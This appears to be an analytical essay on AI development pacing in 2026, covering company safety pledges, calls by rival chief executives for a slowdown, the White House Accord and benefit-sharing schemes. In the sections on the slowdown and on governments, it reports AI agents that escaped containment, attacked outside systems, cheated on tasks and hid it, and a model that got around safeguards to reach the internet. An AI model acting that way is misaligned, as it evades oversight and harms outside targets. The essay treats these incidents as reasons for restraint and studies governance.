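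Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, complained the following month that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Amodei (2026) later wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the idea "made little sense back then" because developers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. He compared studying the safety of 2023 models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, since those models could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of significant deception.

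Competition could also explain the refusal. Nobody could check who had stopped, and a pause would have helped whoever was behind. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced a new AI company, xAI, less than four months later. But Amodei's company, Anthropic, was also behind, and the proposed pause would have let it catch up with GPT-4 while OpenAI paused. Amodei still did not sign, which suggests that his objection was more than an excuse.

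Restraint failed even in 2023, when AI companies earned little, so AI's growing value can't be the only thing that defeats it. It failed then because few of the people in charge saw an immediate danger and none could verify what the others were doing.

### Company pledges and their exits

In September 2023, Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind the dangers it found in testing. OpenAI adopted a similar Preparedness Framework that December. Each company set its own rules, judged its own compliance and could change the rules later.

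In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework to say that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It committed to first confirming that the danger had changed, announcing the adjustment publicly, checking that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keeping its own safeguards at a more protective level. Anthropic's policy had contained a similar provision since October 2024.

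There is a reasonable case for a clause that lets OpenAI relax its safeguards in response to a less careful rival, because strict safeguards on one model prevent little harm once people can get an equally dangerous model elsewhere. The clause also gave OpenAI a way out of its promises as it had more to lose by falling behind. It is a weak deterrent to rivals, since relaxing OpenAI's safeguards would hurt the public more than the rival. It also makes OpenAI's promise depend partly on the behavior of the least careful company that can build a comparable system.

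In February 2026, Anthropic went further and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. It also said that its tests often could not show clearly whether a model had become dangerous, and that the political climate had turned against regulation. The revised policy still provided for delay if Anthropic was leading the race and its leaders thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

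Critics suspected that money mattered more. Anthropic was growing very fast and would go public that November. Days before its shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company, partly because of the February decision. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several prominent safety researchers had also broken with the company by then, and that some of them argued it had pushed the whole industry towards AI that improves itself.

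A company that drops a pledge because it wants to get ahead should resist limits on everyone, since they would make that harder, while a company that only fears being left behind should welcome them. Within seven months, Anthropic was asking for such limits, which fits the fear of being left behind. But the request carried little risk for Anthropic, because the American government showed no sign of granting it.

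### Rival chief executives call for a slowdown

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. He still opposed a complete halt, but two developments had persuaded him that companies should improve their models more slowly.

One was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. Amodei wrote that this had made AI advance drastically faster since about the summer. The other was an incident at OpenAI. During a test that summer, a swarm of the company's AI agents attacked outside targets, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Martin describes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* how the agents broke out of a contained environment to cheat on their tasks and concealed what they were doing. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved no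 better could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He proposed three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators:** each frontier company gives outside experts the same kind of access as its employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- **Democratic coordination:** companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
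- **Global coordination:** democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which lets outsiders see how fast a company is moving but does not slow it down. Fudenberg and Koh do recommend this kind of commitment to reveal internal progress.

Within a day, according to Martin, the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed that development should slow. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman backed safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, but said that pacing did not mean stopping. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed, according to the newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026) in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. Nearly 1,400 employees of frontier companies had also signed a statement calling for the tools needed to pace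 automated AI development.

Greater fear of AI probably explains much of this change. Amodei considered slowing down at two different times, and he cited specific events as his reason for changing his answer. Martin adds that Anthropic had just reported attempts to use its models for research that could help build biological weapons, and that more people were seeing AI's power for themselves.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) is more suspicious, noting that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and asking why the industry should be trusted to police itself. A leader does have less to gain from haste, as in Roussel and colleagues' model. This could explain Amodei's position, but not the support from OpenAI and xAI, which a slowdown might have left behind.

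The companies' support for a joint slowdown may have required little of them. Martin thinks they see their situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without assurance that the other will not take advantage. A company in that position loses nothing by endorsing a joint slowdown that does not yet exist.

Turning the endorsements into an agreement would have taken much more. According to *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), the industry would first have to define a paced rate of development, which could mean limiting capabilities, computing power or the resources devoted to new models rather than existing ones. Companies would then need a way to verify one another's compliance, and the science of verification is young. They would also need the government's consent, partly because antitrust laws that stop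 firms from agreeing to raise prices may also stop developers from agreeing to slow down.

The clearest change in conduct that month came from OpenAI. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Concern about the danger is the most convincing explanation for the delay, although OpenAI also had a commercial interest in fixing a model it could not contain.

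Google's conduct is harder to reconcile with its endorsement. Fear of self-improvement was one of Amodei's two reasons for slowing down. On 29 November, eleven weeks after his essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

### The White House Accord and its missing speed limit

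On 29 September, seventeen days after Amodei's essay, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, though OpenAI sent its president, Greg Brockman. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of controls and audits that it asks of companies training and deploying frontier models:

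1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human intentions, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
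4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

None of these four layers limits how fast a company may advance, how capable its models may become or how much computing power it may use. Fixing a problem might delay a model, but Mascellino describes no rule requiring a company to stop training until the problem is fixed.

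The Accord also creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, though the text acknowledges that laws might eventually make sense. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while Trump adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

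Politics explains the Accord's form better than fear of AI does. After a series of alarming safety failures, the Accord let the administration show that it had acted without accepting the regulation it opposed. The companies could show concern for safety while keeping control of their schedules. Huang signed two weeks after opposing a slowdown, which also suggests that the Accord required little. It was what Downs and colleagues call a shallow agreement.

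Events on the day of the signing illustrated why companies need outside checks. According to Basu, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI also announced products designed to let AI act more independently. Altman said that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could make confident decisions about safety, but it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

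The Accord sets no speed limit, but it could help prepare for one. Outside auditors who know a company's systems could later check whether it was keeping to an agreed pace. Leicht and Singer say pacing requires a shared definition of pacing, a way to check compliance, and a government willing to enforce it. The auditors would provide part of the second, but the companies would still lack the other two.

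### Voluntary steps in November

Amodei published a sequel on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, repeats that a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first, its benefits are great and he believes that companies can build it safely. But he now asks for a law that would slow the frontier, and reports several steps that Anthropic has taken alone:

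- It has delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models from November until at least January.
- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable.
- It has moved dozens of technical staff from capability research to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior researchers.
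- It has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the software that detects misuse.
- It has begun working with embedded evaluators, as it promised in September.

These steps required a greater sacrifice than the statements made in September. Constantin quotes Amodei's remark that six weeks is "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A developer with a three-month lead would lose nearly half of it by delaying six weeks. Parekh reports that Amodei puts the American lead over China at rarely more than six to twelve months, so the same delay would use up 12% to 23% of it. These figures are upper limits because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods during the delay.

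The 14-day rule is much less restrictive. Amodei wants the law to require perhaps 60 to 90 days, according to Nolan. If Anthropic trained a model that advanced the frontier every six months, a 14-day wait would keep the newest model out of capability research for about 8% of the time, and the company would continue that research with older models. A 60-day wait would raise the share to about a third. A fixed wait becomes more restrictive as progress accelerates. If a new model arrived every two months, 14 days would be 23% of the cycle and 60 days would be nearly all of it. A company might therefore accept the rule easily at first but want to drop it when self-improvement made it matter most.

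Pausing releases limits who can use Anthropic's models but not how capable they become. It could even make joint pacing harder by lengthening the gap between development and deployment, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Embedded evaluators could remove this drawback, but only if they can tell rivals or a government what they find.

Amodei says no incident prompted the training delay. In *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Ortutay (2026) quotes him as aiming to hold Anthropic "to a higher standard of safety". Rumours had spread the previous weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find ways to break encryption. According to Nolan, the company had not confirmed them, and some experts thought some of the claims were exaggerated or mistaken.

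Public relations may also have contributed to the delay. More than 100 protesters had gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and the company needed to reassure its critics and staff. Its share price rose by about 7% after the announcement, so investors did not seem to think the delay would cost much. But AI shares fell when several companies called for a slowdown in September, possibly because a joint slowdown threatens the growth of the whole industry, whereas a short delay by one company might reassure its customers.

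Reassigning senior researchers is a more convincing sign of concern than publishing an essay, because their time is scarce and rivals would gladly use it. The delay is harder to judge because outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic would have been ready to start training in November, although embedded evaluators might be able to. The steps also do not restore the promise Anthropic gave up in February. Parekh notes that Amodei calls them experiments, so the company can end them whenever it likes.

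They do fit the February policy, which kept the option of delay for when Anthropic was in the lead. A leader can slow down briefly and still be ahead. If OpenAI or Google overtook Anthropic, the same reasoning would favour speeding up again, even if AI's total value had not changed.

Amodei argues that competition can also strengthen restraint, in what he calls a "race to the top". He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes create similar pressure. Such pressure may work for outside audits, since a company loses little market share by allowing them. It is less likely to work for long delays, since customers and recruits who want the best model will go to a competitor.

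On the same day, OpenAI published its own essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues that companies must continue building smarter AI but should limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, says that Altman and Brockman want laboratories to agree on these limits and to require safeguards before each step up. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's essay, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits, since the proposed limits would evolve.

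An evolving limit can still slow development if someone other than the developer decides when to raise it. OpenAI's proposal would have the same weakness as the 2023 pledges if developers made that decision themselves. But both companies were now asking for rules that would also apply to their competitors.

### What governments have been willing to accept

The American government has opposed slowing down. Leicht and Singer reported in September that Trump was not interested in pacing and that Congress seemed unlikely to act in time. On the day of the Accord, Trump vowed not to stifle a technology that he expects to surpass the Industrial Revolution. Parekh writes that Washington had dismissed the September calls as a hoax. Much of the administration may therefore doubt that the danger is real.

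The government's reliance on AI companies may make it more resistant to a slowdown. Singer notes that these companies have become central to American national security work despite a public dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Martin adds that spending on AI had grown so large that if the leading companies made a decision that hurt their business, it would probably affect the whole American economy. As AI becomes more valuable, more voters, investors and officials would lose from a slowdown, even if no company cheated.

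In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would pause advanced AI development and outlaw superintelligent systems, along with systems that have listed traits that might lead to superintelligence. By early December, Congress had not passed it, and Casar had made a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. After the November elections, Lotz reported growing calls for restrictions as the balance of power in Washington was about to shift.

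An American ban could solve the problem among American developers, because none of them would have to stop alone, but it would not bind Chinese developers. The United States would then be in the position that Anthropic described in February, holding back while a rival continued, but with military power at stake as well as revenue. The bill still shows that political support for restraint can grow as AI becomes more valuable.

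China has also rejected a slowdown. After Amodei's September essay, its foreign ministry dismissed his warnings as "fearmongering". Singer attributes this partly to China's opposition to any American attempt to contain its economic development. He thinks the position could change if Chinese companies saw signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

Amodei's terms would be hard for China to accept even if its leaders shared his fears. He wants to coordinate with China on safety, but he also wants the United States to stay ahead and keep restricting exports of advanced chips. From Beijing's point of view, a slowdown on those terms could make a temporary American lead permanent. An American promise to use that lead generously would face Powell's commitment problem.

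Amodei welcomed steps by the White House to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline is easier to agree on than a slowdown because it gives both sides information about shared dangers without requiring either to give up capability. If it worked, each government would also learn more about accidents that might change its mind about slowing down.

On 30 November, the same day as the essays from Anthropic and OpenAI, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for broader international rules, urging countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

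Burnham has not said that the compact would limit the speed of development, and the compact's topics are closer to those of the White House Accord than to those of a pause agreement. Britain also has less to lose from restraint than the United States or China, because American and Chinese companies own the leading models. Britain's support is evidence that concern has spread, but it is little evidence of what the United States and China would accept.

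### Whether rising value explains the retreat

The table compares the main measures taken or proposed in the second half of 2026.

| Measure | Does it slow frontier development? | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training delay in September | Yes, temporarily | No, the company decides |
| White House Accord | No | No |
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | Yes, for one generation of models | No, the company decides |
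| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Slightly | No, the company decides |
| Anthropic's pause in general releases | No, it limits access | No, the company decides |
| Superintelligence ban introduced in Congress | It would, in the United States | Only if it becomes law |
| Britain's proposed compact | Not as announced | Undecided |

Developers weakened their own pledges between 2025 and February 2026, but they did not also turn against joint limits. The leaders of four major developers supported slowing down in September 2026, when their companies were worth far more than in 2023. This suggests that growing value did not simply make developers keener to advance, since that should have turned them against joint limits too.

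Fear of falling behind explains this combination better. As AI becomes more valuable, a company loses more by holding back alone, so it abandons unilateral promises. It may also become more interested in joint limits, which would protect it from that loss. Players in the laboratory games also cooperated less when they stood to lose more by cooperating alone.

Anthropic and OpenAI then delayed training on their own, at least partly because they had become more afraid of AI itself. Fear of falling behind does not explain the delays. OpenAI acted after a model had escaped its controls, and Amodei cited the same kind of failure. Concern for reputation probably influenced when and how Anthropic presented its measures, but a company that wanted only good publicity could have published the essay without moving its senior researchers.

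This reading rests on a handful of decisions, several of them by one company. AI's value, its dangers and public attention to it also rose together, often for the same reason. For example, a system that can do AI research could help its owner get ahead faster, but it also makes losing control more likely. We therefore can't tell from the record how much each of the three affected these decisions.

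None of the companies has had to accept or reject a verified limit that would bind all its main competitors, a choice that would test its sincerity. The Accord might have offered such a limit, but the White House opposed new rules, so the lack of a speed limit does not show that the companies refused one. If Congress or an international agreement offered such a limit and the companies fought it, the pessimists' explanation would become much stronger.

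Governments have so far struggled mainly to reach an agreement at all. This could indirectly support the pessimists if governments saw little reason to negotiate a slowdown that they expected rising temptation to destroy, but neither Washington nor Beijing gave that as its main objection in September. Washington dismissed the danger, and Beijing suspected an attempt to hold China back. Better evidence of danger might answer Washington's objection, but Beijing would also need terms that did not leave China permanently behind.

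## Sharing AI's gains to make compliance worthwhile

A government that expects an AI agreement to leave its country permanently behind has little reason to sign it or keep it. Benefit-sharing could change this by giving each party a share of AI's gains for as long as it complies. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) discuss it partly as a way for poorer countries to gain from AI and depend less on foreign technology. They also suggest that leading states could offer benefits to countries that follow safety rules. A country that was sure of its share would have less to fear from losing a race.

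*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five conditions that make rival developers more likely to cooperate: high trust, large shared gains from cooperating, small losses for a developer that cooperates alone, small gains for one that exploits the others, and large shared losses if nobody cooperates. Benefit-sharing mainly increases the shared gains. It can also limit what a party loses by holding back alone, if it still receives its share when a rival pulls ahead.

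### How much compliance has to pay

In the earlier model of a repeated agreement, a party gets *c* each year while everyone complies, *d* in the year it cheats and *p* in each year after the agreement collapses. With a discount factor of δ, it will comply if

*c* ≥ (1 − δ)*d* + δ*p*.

The table uses a discount factor of 0.8 and a *p* of 1, and supposes that restraint alone pays 2 a year.

| Payoff in the year of cheating (*d*) | Yearly payoff needed for compliance | Extra payment needed |
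|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4 | None |
| 6 | 2 | None |
| 11 | 3 | 1 |
| 21 | 5 | 3 |
| 41 | 9 | 7 |

If *d* starts at 3 and grows by 20% a year, restraint alone deters cheating for nearly four years. An extra payment of 1 a year extends this to about seven years, and a payment of 3 to nearly eleven. If the parties can foresee when a fixed payment will become too small to deter cheating, the agreement may not last even that long, because expecting it to collapse then could lead them to cheat earlier.

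A package that grows with *d* avoids this problem. Each extra unit of *d* raises the payment needed by only 0.2, because a party can win the prize by cheating only once but receives the payment every year it complies. A payment equal to a fifth of the current *d* would be enough however large *d* became. A party that expected its payments to grow by 20% a year forever would need only 4% of *d*, because it would have so much to lose later, but that share might not be enough once growth stopped.

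To reward compliance, governments could offer a percentage of AI revenue, or shares in AI companies, instead of a fixed sum. The value of the reward would then rise and fall with AI's commercial value. It would fall behind AI's total value if AI's military value grew faster than revenue.

Some recipients would need more than others to keep complying. A leader who may soon lose office, with an effective discount factor of about 0.71, would need 3.9 a year instead of 3 when *d* is 11, and 6.8 instead of 5 when *d* is 21. The amount needed rises much more if cheating could bring a decisive advantage. If cheating carried a 10% chance of a lead worth 50 in every later year, deterring it would take 5.3 a year instead of 1.4, even with *d* at 3.

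Payments give a party a reason to comply only if they stop when it cheats. A party that cheated secretly would keep collecting them until the others found out, so if discovery takes a year, an extra payment of 1 has to rise to 1.25 to deter cheating as well. Dennis and colleagues warn that benefit-sharing may be redundant if AI's benefits spread quickly through ordinary markets. That rapid spread would be good for poorer countries, but it would leave leading states with little to withhold from a country that broke the rules.

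### Why two rivals cannot just pay each other

Suppose that two equal states each get 2 a year from restraint and could each get 11 by cheating, and that each needs 3 a year to comply. If one pays the other 1, the recipient will comply, but the payer will have only 1 left and will be more tempted to cheat than before. Together they need 6 and have 4, so moving money between them cannot close the gap. If the payoff from cheating, *d*, rises to 21, they need 10 together.

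Transfers can work when one party is much less tempted to cheat than the other. A state that gets 5 a year from restraint and could get 6 by cheating needs only 2 to comply. It could pay 1 to a more tempted state, and both would keep the agreement. This could describe a leading state that pays countries without frontier AI not to start their own programmes. Dennis and colleagues suggest that such a country might gain more from the payments than from a risky race it would probably lose. The model fits the United States and China less well, because both would be giving up a chance to lead.

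If two rivals are equally tempted to break an agreement, they need one that produces more value in total. They could let AI spread through medicine and industry without advancing the frontier, or let the frontier advance slowly and share the results. A full pause is harder to support this way because it produces fewer new gains to share. Other countries could also contribute, since a catastrophe would harm them too, but each would prefer to leave it to the others.

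### Whether abundance weakens the wish to take everything

AI might eventually increase total wealth so much that rivals stop caring about taking all of it. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, made this argument in a 2018 talk about what he calls "Paretotopia", a future in which nearly everyone is far better off. Extra wealth is worth less to someone who is already rich. If AI makes everyone's share enormous, a state would gain little by taking the rest and would risk its own large share by trying.

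The table gives a simple version with illustrative numbers. Two equal states can share the world's wealth, or one can try to take it all. The state that tries gets everything if it succeeds and keeps half of its pre-AI wealth if it fails. It values each doubling of its wealth equally.

| Growth in world wealth | Chance of success needed to justify the attempt |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Tenfold | 81% |
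| A hundredfold | 88% |
| A thousandfold | 92% |

The effect is stronger if the value of extra wealth falls faster as people get richer. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, which Jones considers more plausible, the chance needed rises from 67% with no growth to 99.7% with a hundredfold increase.

One reply is that states also want status and security, which are relative. A state that cares about its share of world power has half if it shares and all of it if it wins, however rich the world becomes. If failure would halve its share, it needs a 50% chance of success in every row of the table. It may also want supremacy for defence, because it expects its rival to seize any lead it leaves open. Drexler answers that abundance could also pay for strong defences, built so that each side can verify they are of little use for attack. If that is possible, rivals would have less reason to fear each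 other's growth.

Drexler's argument is more convincing about greed than about fear. It also concerns wealth that may arrive long after the parties have to decide whether to comply. At an annual discount factor of 0.8, a benefit twenty years away counts for about 1% of its full value. So a government that thinks a rival could overtake it next year would have little reason to comply for the sake of promised abundance, unless some of the benefits arrived early.

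### What governments could share

The proposals differ in who would pay and in what a cheat would lose.

| Proposal | Who pays | Who receives | What the benefit depends on | What happens after a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing power or models | Leading states and AI companies | Mainly countries without frontier AI | Following agreed safety rules | Providers can end online access, but cannot recall chips or downloaded models |
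| Market access | Governments and firms, which bear the cost of regulation | Every certified country | Certified regulation of civilian AI | The country loses trade in AI products and chips |
| Windfall clause | Any signatory with enormous profits | People around the world | The size of the company's profits | A court can order the company to pay |
| Joint laboratory | Member states | All members | Joining the treaty and obeying its limits | The laboratory can withhold later benefits |

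Dennis and colleagues divide what countries could share into the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and money. They point out that a provider can grant, adjust or withdraw computing power delivered over the internet. This makes it a better incentive than a shipment of chips, which a country would keep after breaking the agreement. A model that runs on the provider's own computers has the same advantage over one that anyone can download.

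A recipient may not want to depend on a benefit that a foreign government can switch off. Dennis and colleagues warn that a leading state could break its promise after others had come to rely on it, leaving them more vulnerable than before. It could also attach unrelated demands, such as requiring them to use only its companies' cloud services. A benefit that is easier to withdraw deters cheating better, but a cautious government will value it less.

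Present efforts to share AI's gains are tiny compared with the sums that could tempt a party to cheat. The American government's Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI pledged $100 million for training and access in developing countries. The five largest American technology firms spent about 3,800 times as much on capital projects in 2025. Foreign aid is not an encouraging precedent either, since only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the United Nations' target of 0.7% of national income in 2023.

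An international body could make access less dependent on one government. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a Frontier AI Collaborative, which would build or buy advanced systems with money from its members and development programmes, then distribute them to places that commercial developers neglect. More speculatively, the Collaborative could give states a legitimate way to obtain powerful AI, so they would feel less need to compete for it.

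Other proposals would give a joint laboratory sole control of the most advanced AI. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) combines such a laboratory with a global moratorium on advanced AI elsewhere. All signatories would share its benefits, but for security reasons not all would have access to its research. The paper argues that countries would still join for the economic benefits and greater safety. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that some proposals would let only a joint laboratory train models that take more than 10²³ or 10²⁴ calculations. Outside estimates put GPT-4, released in 2023, well above both figures, so unless governments raised these limits, companies would have to give up work they already do.

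A joint laboratory would do more than a transfer to increase total value, because its members would get new medicines and other advances while avoiding a race. But it would also put the world's best AI in a few buildings, and if the host country seized them, it would gain a lead over every other country. Spreading the computers across several countries, so that no country could run the most capable systems alone, could reduce that danger.

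### Access to the AI market

Access to trade is a benefit that grows automatically with AI's commercial value. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. It would check that a country had adopted minimum safety standards and could enforce them, for example by licensing large training projects and data centres. Certified countries would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

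Civil aviation already works similarly. A United Nations agency sets standards and audits how well each country supervises its airlines. If American regulators find that a country falls short, they can bar its airlines from the United States. China and the European Union have related rules, so any country that wants its airlines to fly to the largest markets has to meet at least some of the standards.

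Trager and colleagues suggest that a country should have to write these trade restrictions into its own law before it can be certified. Normally, governments have to find the political will to punish a violator, and each would rather leave the expense to others. Under this rule, punishment would happen unless governments acted to prevent it. But if a very large market left, others might drop their restrictions too, and the departures could spread until the system collapsed.

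Smaller countries could take part cheaply, because the organisation would offer to monitor companies for governments that lacked the staff to do it. Countries with leading companies worry that inspectors might pass on trade secrets. Trager and colleagues note that some states are believed to have used the International Atomic Energy Agency to learn nuclear secrets. Under their plan, national regulators would deal with the companies, and the international body would examine only the regulators.

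Market access would be a strong incentive for a country that hopes to sell AI products abroad. It would do less to restrain the United States or China, which have large markets of their own and could shut others out in return. The plan also leaves out military AI, where Trager and colleagues expect agreement to come more slowly. A government could therefore keep its certificate while its military pursued the kind of lead that most tempts countries to break out.

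### The fund behind the ozone treaty

The 1987 Montreal Protocol combined trade restrictions with payments. It required members to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and aerosols that destroy the ozone layer, and to stop trading them with countries that had not joined. Developing countries with low consumption got an extra ten years to comply. China and India still held back from joining because they expected to need many more refrigerators and did not want to pay for costlier substitutes.

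In 1990, the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to create a fund through which richer countries would pay poorer countries' extra costs of switching to safer chemicals. The fund would start with $160 million over three years, plus $80 million if China and India joined the treaty. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Donors and recipients have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs the fund, and the parties renegotiate the fund's size every three years. By 2009, every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty.

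The amended treaty also bound the donors, because it says that developing countries' ability to comply will depend on the promised money and technology. If a country reported that it had not received enough help, the others could not start proceedings against it until they had considered the matter. An AI agreement could use a similar rule to protect recipients if a leading state stopped sharing.

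Money did not prevent all cheating. The fund had agreed to pay China about $150 million to close its CFC factories, but in 2018 scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one CFC. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell. Scientists had detected the breach by sampling the air, without having to enter a factory, but no comparable signal would reveal a secret AI project.

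The ozone fund shows that payments can persuade countries to join when the cost of complying is holding them back. Its task was much easier than an AI fund's would be, because a country that went on making CFCs gained cheaper refrigerators but no power over its neighbours. The ozone fund therefore had to cover only the waiting cost, whereas an AI fund would also have to offset the breakout prize. The largest payer, the United States, also had its own reason to support restraint. In 1988, American officials estimated that cutting CFCs would bring the country benefits worth dozens of times the cost even if no other country acted.

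### Whether a winner would pay

Companies may also be less tempted to race if the winner has to share its profits. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies sign a binding promise to give away part of any extraordinary profits. In its example, a company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on those between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. If world output were $268 trillion in 2060, as the paper supposes, a company that made $5 trillion in profit that year would pay $488 billion, or about 10% of its profits.

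The payments rise with AI's value, but they do not depend on whether anyone holds back. In the model above, the clause works by lowering *d*. If *d* is 11 and restraint is worth 2 a year, giving away half the prize would lower *d* to 5.5, which is low enough for compliance, but giving away 10% would lower it only to 9.9. A state could not give away a military lead this way.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a pledge to the model from *Racing to the Precipice*, in which rivals neglect safety in order to finish first. In the paper's standard case, two firms do not yet know which is ahead, and each considers the other's victory half as bad as a disaster. The paper's formula puts the chance of disaster at 23%. If both firms pledge to give away the entire prize, neither gains by rushing, and the risk falls to zero. Both are better off signing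 if they value a dollar given away at about 58 cents or more.

The pledge is more attractive when the risk of disaster is higher. With ten firms instead of two, the risk is about 65%, and a firm gains by signing even if it values a donated dollar at only 19 cents. The pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs, so signing first doesn't put a firm at a disadvantage. A leader may still refuse if it is so far ahead that it can take full precautions and win anyway, because signing would cost it money without making it safer.

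This result assumes that the winner pays. O’Keefe and colleagues consider several ways in which a company might avoid doing so:

- It could move profits to another company in the same group, but the clause could cover the whole group.
- It could pay the money to shareholders first, but American law requires a company to allow for its debts before it pays dividends.
- It could sell its AI to a company that had not signed, but the price would count as profit, so the clause would apply to the sale.

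These answers are reasonable while courts can enforce a contract. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with a windfall might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. No court could hold a state with a decisive advantage to its promise, which would have the weakness that Powell identified in promises by rising powers.

The best remedy is to transfer assets before anyone has won. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a company could give shares to a non-profit instead of promising cash, and that small payments should begin well before profits become enormous. Rival states could hold shares in each other's AI companies, or place money with a neutral country. A winner could still confiscate these assets, but it would have to take them back openly instead of merely failing to pay.

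Companies also become less willing to promise to share their gains as AI's value rises, so such promises are easiest to obtain while large profits still look remote. O'Keefe and colleagues calculate that the clause would cost a company about $650 million today if it had a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060. By the same method, a company with a 50% chance of reaching that profit in five years would face an expected cost of about $1.4 trillion. OpenAI's history is consistent with this pattern. It initially capped investors' returns and promised the rest to its non-profit parent, but removed the cap in a 2025 restructuring that left the non-profit with about a quarter of the company.

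### When shared technology helps a cheat

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, is the best-known attempt to offer a dangerous technology's benefits in return for restraint. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and agreed to IAEA inspections. In return, they gained a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of help developing it. The five recognised nuclear powers also promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers an equivalent treaty for AI and how governments could encourage countries to join. Dennis and colleagues suggest that the United States could revive the approach of Atoms for Peace, the programme of civilian nuclear aid that President Eisenhower proposed in 1953.

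In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's offer of peaceful nuclear technology to countries that forgo weapons probably explains only part of this. Many countries that could have built weapons relied on American protection instead, and both superpowers pressed their allies not to build them. An AI agreement might need similar guarantees, since shared money and medicines would not protect a country from a rival's secret lead.

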